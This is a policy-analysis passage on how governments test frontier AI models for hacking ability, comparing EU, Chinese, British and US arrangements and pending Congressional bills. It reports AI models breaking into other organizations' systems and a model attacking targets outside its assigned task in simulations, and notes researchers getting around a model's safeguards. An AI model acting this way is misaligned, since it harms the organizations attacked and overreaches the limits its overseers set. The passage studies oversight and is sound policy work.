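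The Commission sent its first binding requests for information in late August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the Commission questioned roughly ten companies with the most advanced models on safety and roughly 20 companies on copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the number of companies that received copyright requests at more than 30. Virkkunen's numbers fit better with the Commission's overall total of more than 30, reported in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*.

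The safety questions covered model security, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. The Commission included guidance on how outside evaluations should work and how much time they need. It was still reviewing the replies in October. A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, but a wrong or misleading reply can lead to a fine.

None of this amounts to a state test before release. Developers don't have to wait for the Commission's approval, though the Commission can evaluate models itself to check compliance or investigate a risk. These evaluations may become more common, since the Commission is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models. It also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel advises the Commission and is not a testing staff like AISI's.

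The EU rules also have gaps before and after a model's release, although Virkkunen says they cover the whole life cycle. A developer must assess a model before selling it, but the act excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market. OpenAI's internal research model, which did most of the damage at Hugging Face, may therefore have been outside the act, but GPT-5.6 Sol was on general release by then. After release, the Commission can order a company to recall an open model, but it can't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

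#### The link to NIS2

The EU's main law on protecting infrastructure is the NIS2 directive of 2022. It requires organizations in sectors such as energy, water, health and banking to manage their security risks and report significant incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. National authorities enforce it, while the AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models.

The two laws overlap mainly after an incident. The AI Act counts a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident, and the Code of Practice gives developers two days to report one after learning that their model was involved. A waterworks that was attacked would report to its national authority, and the developer would report to the AI Office. Neither law gives the waterworks a right to see the results of a model's hacking tests before the model is released. The AI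 Act also has separate rules for AI that operators use as a safety component in infrastructure, but the EU has postponed these until December 2027.

### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it wants to offer the Chinese public a service that can influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this covers most general chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, counted 302 generative AI services that had completed the filing by the end of 2024.

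The provider assesses the service or hires a firm to do it, and submits the results to the regulator's local office. Officials also question the models directly. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot on politically sensitive subjects. A service that fails cannot lawfully open to the public, so this is in effect a licensing regime, unlike the American, British or European arrangements.

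The technical standard of February 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, sets out what the assessment covers. A provider must have at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks and check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 percent of those answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer, but no more than 5 percent of a sample of harmless ones. The assessment also includes checks on the training data.

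The 31 risks include content that threatens the state, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and violations of privacy. The list does not explicitly include helping someone break into a computer, but a general item on illegal content could cover instructions for an attack. Testers would in any case learn little about a model's hacking ability from checking its written answers.

The standard is more relevant to operators that use AI. It calls for accurate and reliable answers when a service is used in critical information infrastructure, automatic control or medicine. Separate regulations from 2021 cover the protection of the infrastructure itself and require operators to inspect their own networks every year. They do not require anyone to test whether a new AI model could break in.

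A Chinese government-backed committee on cybersecurity standards warned in September 2024 that attackers could use AI to find and exploit flaws. Chinese agencies may well test models' hacking ability in secret, but China has no publicly known equivalent of the NSA's benchmark or AISI's cyber ranges. The best public measurements of Chinese models' hacking ability come from the American and British governments.

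### Other national programs

The OECD lists institutes similar to AISI in Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore, and Australia has set one up on the British model. A country with an institute does not necessarily get to test the best American models before release. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan said in August that only Britain and the United States had such access. He has an interest in making Britain look special, but the EU's trouble getting access to Mythos Preview supports his claim.

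South Korea has gone further in law than most of these countries. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce those models' risks. Like the EU's rules, the Act does not require the government to test models before release.

### Allies' access to American models

Nearly all the models that worried governments in 2026 came from American companies, so allied testers depended on those companies and, increasingly, on the US government. By May, AISI was the only European authority that had tested Mythos Preview. The European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic by then without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5-Cyber model without being pressed.

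The US export controls of June then cut off every foreigner from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After the controls ended, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of testing before a release. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

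Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior American official calls this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This could be consistent with AISI's early access to Astra, since the US review may have finished first.

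The evidence shows that the administration made a request, though some accounts say it "blocked" access. The companies still had reason to take the request seriously after what Commerce had done to Anthropic in June. Outsiders had asked whether the unpublished framework affects sharing with foreign governments. The report partly answers that question by showing that officials were trying to control such sharing, whatever the framework says.

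The official explained that Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. This partly makes sense, because if a model can find flaws in software that American hospitals use, each additional organization that holds it increases the risk of a leak. But AISI has handled unreleased models since 2024, and making it wait deprives American officials of a second opinion. In AISI's simulations, for instance, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task, behavior that the NSA's test of hacking ability might have missed.

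Access had improved by 12 October, when Narayan announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes his warning that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

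Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would only partly solve this problem, because a developer could choose not to sell it there. The Commission has the same difficulty, because its powers cover only models on the EU market. An attacker who stole a model that Anthropic offers only to American organizations could still use it to break into a Belgian hospital, and the AI Act would probably give the Commission no right to examine the model beforehand.

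Foreign companies that can't use Mythos 5.1 also lose out. A Canadian utility without access, for example, has to look for flaws with a weaker model or wait for someone else to find them. Two British government pilots used frontier AI to find and help fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in public systems, ITPro reports. The pilots may not have used the restricted models, so the figure doesn't show how much access to those models would add.

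When American partners repair shared software, foreign users are eventually protected too, but a flaw in that software puts all its users at risk at once. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. An American hospital and a French one running the same PHP software needed the same fix. Warning only American defenders early would have left the French hospital exposed for longer, and attackers could have used what they learned there to prepare for their next target.

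### Joint testing

The United States and Britain have the closest partnership. They agreed in April 2024 to work together and tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that in October 2025 both companies described work with AISI and the NIST center on finding weaknesses in their safeguards. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 showed that the two governments could still publish results together. But that model was Chinese and due for open release, so the US government had little to protect by excluding British testers.

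A wider network of national institutes has run joint exercises since late 2024. In a 2025 exercise, Britain led a part on cybersecurity, where participants compared ways of testing AI agents. The exercises helped the institutes find out why the same model got different scores in different countries. The institutes used models that were already available, and did not decide in these exercises whether anyone could release a model.

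At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. One of its four proposed principles would let independent experts check how developers manage the risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. President Trump had already dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme" in September. AISI doesn't need his agreement to teach other governments how to build a cyber range, but it can't promise them an unreleased American model to test on it.

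## Whether Congress should make testing mandatory

Under President Trump's order, a developer can legally refuse to let the government test its model. On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. It would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models before releasing them and, in most cases, to follow the agency's recommendations.

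A similar earlier bill, introduced in the Senate in December 2024 and summarized in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have created an office to review models for national security risks and prohibited companies from deploying risky ones. It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

### The argument for a legal duty

Supporters of mandatory testing argue that some models could help attackers do grave harm to power, water or hospitals, and that tests can identify those models in time. They also argue that companies won't always submit their models voluntarily or wait for the results, and that a law would be fairer and more accountable than leaving the matter to officials' discretion. Someone who accepts all these claims has good reason to support mandatory testing, but could still oppose having the NSA run the tests or letting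 the government hold a model back.

#### Grave harm

Nobody has documented an attack in which AI shut down a utility's equipment, and the Minnesota attackers stopped a pump with no known help from AI. Sceptics can fairly object to burdening an industry over a danger that has appeared only in simulations. The reply is that the simulations are no longer reassuring, since a version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial plant in 3 of 10 attempts. If Congress waited for the first real case, it would also be acting very late.

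Whether the risk of grave harm justifies mandatory testing depends on the cost of a review. Suppose a 30-day delay costs a developer and its customers $300 million, and a serious attack on the power grid would cost $50 billion. The review is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of such an attack by at least 0.6 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible for the first model able to break into a new kind of system, but not for a routine update to a chatbot. The risk of grave harm therefore supports mandatory testing for only a few models.

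#### Finding the danger in time

Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, despite extensive testing beforehand. A clean result from a mandatory review could therefore give false comfort. Scores near a threshold are also uncertain, and a month is too short for most software makers to fix what the testers find.

Supporters of mandatory testing can defend tests of capability better than tests of safeguards. If a model completes an attack, testers know it has that capability, even if they may have missed others. Officials can also act on the result before every flaw is repaired, for example by giving the maker of a vulnerable program early access to the model. Tests are good enough to justify examining a model, but Congress would be unwise to treat a pass as proof of safety.

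#### Whether companies will cooperate

The claim that companies won't always cooperate has the least evidence behind it. Five major American developers had testing agreements with the NIST center by May 2026, and none has publicly refused a test. On the day President Trump signed the June order, Representative Gottheimer's office said in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the order's voluntary nature "lacks real teeth". In it, Gottheimer accepted that "good actors" had worked with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but added that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm".

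He has a point, because a company can cooperate with a test and still refuse to wait for the results. A company is most tempted to do this when a rival is about to release something better. If David Sacks's account is right, Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5.

Ten House members from both parties made a related argument in a letter of 15 September, citing the Hugging Face attack. They wrote that Congress can't rely on companies' "clearly risky testing protocols and self-selected public reporting", according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that they also cited OpenAI's slowness to notice the attack. The incident is good evidence that companies miss things, but not that they withhold models from government testers.

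Foreign companies that publish their models' weights are probably the least likely to volunteer for testing, and they would also be the hardest for Congress to regulate. Congress could fine a Chinese developer that does business in the United States or bar American websites from hosting its models, but people could still download copies elsewhere. A mandate would make the most difference for an American company that has a very capable model and doesn't want to delay its release for testing. There may be few such companies, but just one could cause the harm that supporters of a mandate fear.

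#### Law or discretion

Five Democratic senators told the administration in their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that a "rigorous, predictable" process for evaluating models "requires a statutory framework". They argued that clear rules would strengthen national security because companies and their customers would still have reason to build and use trusted American models. The announcement from Senator Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), called the government's responses to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models "haphazard".

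Opponents fear that a law would give officials more political leverage over companies. To stop a release now, the Commerce Department has to stretch export rules, and courts might reject that interpretation. Under a testing law, a president could lawfully hold back the model of a company that had criticized him, citing a classified test that no outsider could check.

A statute can limit officials with criteria, deadlines and appeals, and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic had none of these. But supporters of mandatory testing can make this argument only for a bill that contains such limits. Congress would also have to restrict the use of export controls against models. Otherwise a developer could pass the new review and still receive an export-control letter.

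### The American AI Security Act

The Commerce Department would write the rules for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, MeriTalk reports. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version.

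The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This is broader than the June order's test, which covers only hacking. Each review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, but could go ahead if the government did not finish the review on time.

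Suppose the law is in force and a developer submits a covered model on 1 March. The first period ends on 31 March and an extension would end on 30 April. In the table, the developer needs 12 days to carry out any recommendations.

| What the NSA does | When the developer can release |
| --- | --- |
| Finishes on 31 March with no recommendations | 31 March |
| Recommends a stronger filter on 31 March | 12 April |
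| Extends the review and recommends the filter on 30 April | 12 May |
| Extends the review and does not finish by 30 April | After 30 April |
| Neither finishes nor extends by 31 March | After 31 March |

The automatic release prevents officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. It also gives the NSA a reason to issue broad recommendations on the last day, since asking for changes would delay the release longer than missing the deadline would.

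A more serious problem is that the deadline limits how long the review takes but not how long the developer waits. If the NSA recommended holding the model until a software company had patched a flaw, and the patch took the customary 90 days from 31 March, the release would move to 29 June. The word "generally" in MeriTalk's account suggests exceptions. A fair law would need a quick way for developers to contest advice they consider unnecessary or impossible to follow.

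"Substantial modifications" would also need a careful definition. A developer that substantially changed its model every two months would have a version under review for half the year, or all year if the NSA always used its extension. Customers could keep using the previous version during each review, but they would have to wait for any fixes in the new one, including security fixes.

The effect on infrastructure depends largely on whether giving the model to trusted partners counts as a release. If it does, hospitals' software suppliers could wait up to 60 days before they could start looking for flaws with it. If it doesn't, partners could work on repairs during the NSA's review, but more people would have a model that the government had not finished examining. Allowing this early access looks better for defenders as long as the partners are few and well protected.

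Gottheimer says outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right where testing involves classified hacking methods. But the NSA would also need far more capacity under mandatory testing than under a voluntary scheme, because it would lose its say over a release if it put off reviewing the submission.

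### Other bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would make testing mandatory. A company would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The NSA would then offer security guidance, which the company could ignore.

The bill covers any model that performs very well, or "could be modified" to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Read literally, this could include a harmless open model that someone might retrain on attack code. A new board at NIST would develop the evaluations used to decide which abilities count. It would include people chosen by NIST, Commerce, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury, and outside experts, some from AI companies. Members could not vote on matters that would directly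 benefit their employers. This arrangement is sounder than the June order's, under which the NSA director both sets the threshold and applies it.

Warner's enforcement provisions are weak. The minimum fine is $100,000 a day, which a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year earns in under three minutes. The Attorney General would first have to warn the company and give it seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. A company could therefore release an untested model, keep selling it for a week after the warning, and then withdraw it without paying a fine. Withdrawal would achieve very little if the company had already published the model's weights.

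The most useful part of the bill for infrastructure is a secure test site at the NSA. Infrastructure operators, and the companies that make or maintain their computer systems, could go there before a model's release to test it against those systems. A maker of pump controllers, for example, could try the model against its own product. Three weeks is a short time to repair a controller, but the maker would at least know what to work on.

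In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would put the testing in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a computing threshold would have to participate and could not deploy a model without complying. Violators would face steep daily fines. The department would also have to produce a plan for permanent federal oversight. The bill's computing threshold would have the same strengths and gaps as the one in President Biden's order.

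*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a U.S. House bill written by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, after they circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act in June. Under the bill's July text, licensed private bodies called independent verification organizations would assess the largest developers' safety plans, governance and risk monitoring. This is an audit of the developer, so it wouldn't necessarily show whether a particular model could break into a power company. But unlike a test before release, it could catch the kind of poor monitoring that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

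The July text would also override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critical commentary, calls this a gamble because the federal version might not survive review. It also points out that the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, although the bill lets members of the public report incidents confidentially. An employee who sees a dangerous test could therefore report it, but would have less protection from being fired than under the June draft.

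State laws, mainly California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315, require safety disclosures, incident reports and audits. The Illinois measure is the first to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to ML Strategies. These laws don't require developers to submit unreleased models for government testing.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan has since been rewriting her bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

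The AI Kill Switch Act deals with models that are already running. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to report incidents and build the means to carry out such orders.

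Such a power could limit the damage from a model that testers had wrongly passed or that its developer never planned to release. It wouldn't work on weights that people had already downloaded. It is also open to the same political abuse as a power to block releases, perhaps more so, because cutting off a model that hospitals and banks use every day would hurt many more people.

| Bill | Who examines what | Power over the model | Latest reported step |
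| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA tests the model | Developers must generally follow recommendations before release | In two House committees after introduction on 10 November 2026 |
| Warner's bill | The NSA tests the model | None once the developer has given 21 days' access | Bill text, July 2026 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy tests the model | No deployment without compliance | Proposed in 2025 |
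| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private bodies audit the company | Audits, not approval of each model | Trahan was revising it in November 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No test before release | Homeland Security can order a shutdown or slowdown | Unveiled 23 July 2026 |

### What companies and critics want

In June 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory tests run by the NIST center. It agrees with Gottheimer that testing should be mandatory, but not about who should do it. The center can explain its findings to a developer's engineers because its work is mostly unclassified, while the NSA knows more about how governments attack networks. Gottheimer's doubts about outside testers don't apply to the center, which is a government office and can arrange classified tests with other agencies. A sensible division would have the center run the main review and the NSA run the part that requires classified information.

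Anthropic has gone further in one respect, by supporting a legal power to block dangerous models. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops. These evaluators could see problems during training, a period that neither a 21-day nor a 30-day review would cover.

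In May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a more gradual route. Companies would have to pass a security review to qualify for government contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The NIST center would lead work on mandatory requirements, and Congress would create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department. The contract rule would be legally secure but, like other purchasing conditions, would bind only companies that want the government's business.

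The group would apply its requirements to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Exempting the smallest firms partly answers the objection that mandatory testing would entrench large ones, which can more easily afford lawyers, secure facilities and a month's delay in releasing a product. But a fast-growing firm would face the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders. A size threshold would also miss a small company that turned someone else's open model into an excellent hacking tool. A quick, free first test could address both problems better than a size threshold, if the government had the staff to run it.

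Concerns about delay and about China are closely connected. President Trump argued on 14 September that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies and that restrictions could help China. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who testified to a House committee before the 2026 bills appeared, made the broader case for a moratorium on new AI mandates. He argued that a moratorium would give innovators "breathing space", whereas importing European-style rules would weaken the country's competitiveness and security.

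A 60-day delay is a real drawback, but it would not by itself give China the lead in hacking ability, because it is shorter than AISI's July estimate of the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones, many of them Chinese. A developer can also train its next model while the NSA examines the current one, so it can stay 60 days behind its old schedule rather than fall further behind with each release. The objection would be much stronger if reviews often ran past their deadlines, or if companies needed the revenue from one model to pay for the next.

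Although a review delays release, it could also hinder China's hackers by finding a serious flaw in software that American utilities use, which they could no longer exploit once it is fixed. But a review would help those hackers if it kept the model from defenders while Chinese developers caught up, which is another reason to let trusted partners start using the model early.

Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, the two policy writers who had questioned the White House's authority to impose vetting, favor voluntary testing with the NIST center. This would avoid most constitutional problems and keep the trust that the center's access depends on. But testing is voluntary only if officials don't use their other powers, and in June they used them. To work as intended, the proposal would probably need a law that stops Commerce from punishing a company for declining a test.

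Congress could also strengthen voluntary testing. The June draft by Trahan and Obernolte would have written the NIST center into law and authorized $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Another House bill would establish an AI research and evaluation center, and the House science committee advanced it on 25 June, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Money and a legal basis would help under any of these proposals, because the government would miss deadlines for mandatory tests if it lacked the staff to run them.

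### Free speech and due process

A developer could challenge a mandatory review under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference. Courts have not settled whether the amendment protects a model's weights.

The closest cases concern computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that a mathematician could publish encryption source code without an export license, partly because programmers use such code to exchange ideas. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

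Developers would have a harder time arguing that weights are speech, because nobody writes them line by line or can read an idea in them. The government could also rely on *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A review limited to whether a model can break into computers fits that reasoning well.

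The model's answers look more like speech, since they are usually words that somebody wants to read. But in an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Even if it isn't the company's speech, users may have a right to receive it. The NSA would take less legal risk by recommending a filter that stops the model from running attacks than one that stops it from explaining how past attacks worked.

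If releasing a model is speech, a mandatory review might be a prior restraint, meaning an official ban on speech before it happens. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after the speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government's best precedent is from 1979, when a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on it.

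Congress could work from the Supreme Court's decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a board that approved films. The Court allowed advance review only if the censor had to act within a short fixed period, go to court itself to stop a film, and prove its case there, and only if a judge ruled promptly. The American AI Security Act's deadlines would help with the first requirement. To meet the others, the NSA would have to ask a judge to block a model's release, but under the bill as MeriTalk describes it, developers generally have to comply first.

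This stricter standard may not apply to a company that sells access to a model as a commercial service, but a researcher who publishes weights for others to study has a better claim to it. The developers whose releases are hardest to undo may therefore have the strongest free-speech argument against review. Warner's bill carries less constitutional risk because the government could not stop a release after the 21 days, but the bill still imposes a wait.

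A developer denied approval could also argue that the government had taken its property or liberty without due process. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) involved a company owned by Chinese citizens that President Obama had ordered, on security grounds, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. An appeals court held that the company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to rebut that evidence. The government did not have to disclose the classified evidence.

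An AI developer has at least as much at stake as Ralls did. Companies can release models freely today, so a court would probably treat the refusal of a license as taking away a freedom they already have. The government might respond that nobody has a property right in a license that officials have not yet granted.

How much due process a company is owed depends on what it stands to lose, how likely officials are to make a mistake, how much further safeguards would help, and how much they would burden the government. With hacking tests, the chance of a mistake is high enough to matter. A reasonable law would give the developer written reasons, the unclassified test records and a few days to show that the testers had made an error. Someone other than the tester would then decide, and a judge could examine any classified evidence in private. The automatic release in Gottheimer's bill would not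 protect a developer from a mistaken result, because it applies only when the government is late.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Gottheimer and Lawler filed theirs less than eight weeks before that date. One of the sponsors has already spoken of taking up such legislation in the next Congress, and warned that members can't "boil the ocean on day one".

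Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. This gives the new majority a reason to act, although voters who are angry about a nearby data center may have no opinion on NSA testing.

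Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need two-thirds of each chamber. That means 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member votes and no Democrat defects.

Republicans Hawley, Lawler, Moran and Obernolte have each backed a bill on frontier AI. Moran also co-chairs the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen members had joined by the end of November. But these Republicans support different measures, and a Republican who accepts private audits may reject a government veto.

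Democrats don't fully agree either. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, although Trahan had led the draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It is also unclear who will take charge of AI policy in the House. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Gottheimer's bill went to two committees, so it could get caught in a similar dispute over authority.

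Incident reporting and audits of AI companies seem more likely to pass than a mandatory NSA review. Trahan's bill covers both, several states already require one or the other, and the six companies that signed the White House accord have promised outside audits. President Trump would find it harder to veto a bill that wrote those promises into law than one that created federal preclearance, which his order disclaims.
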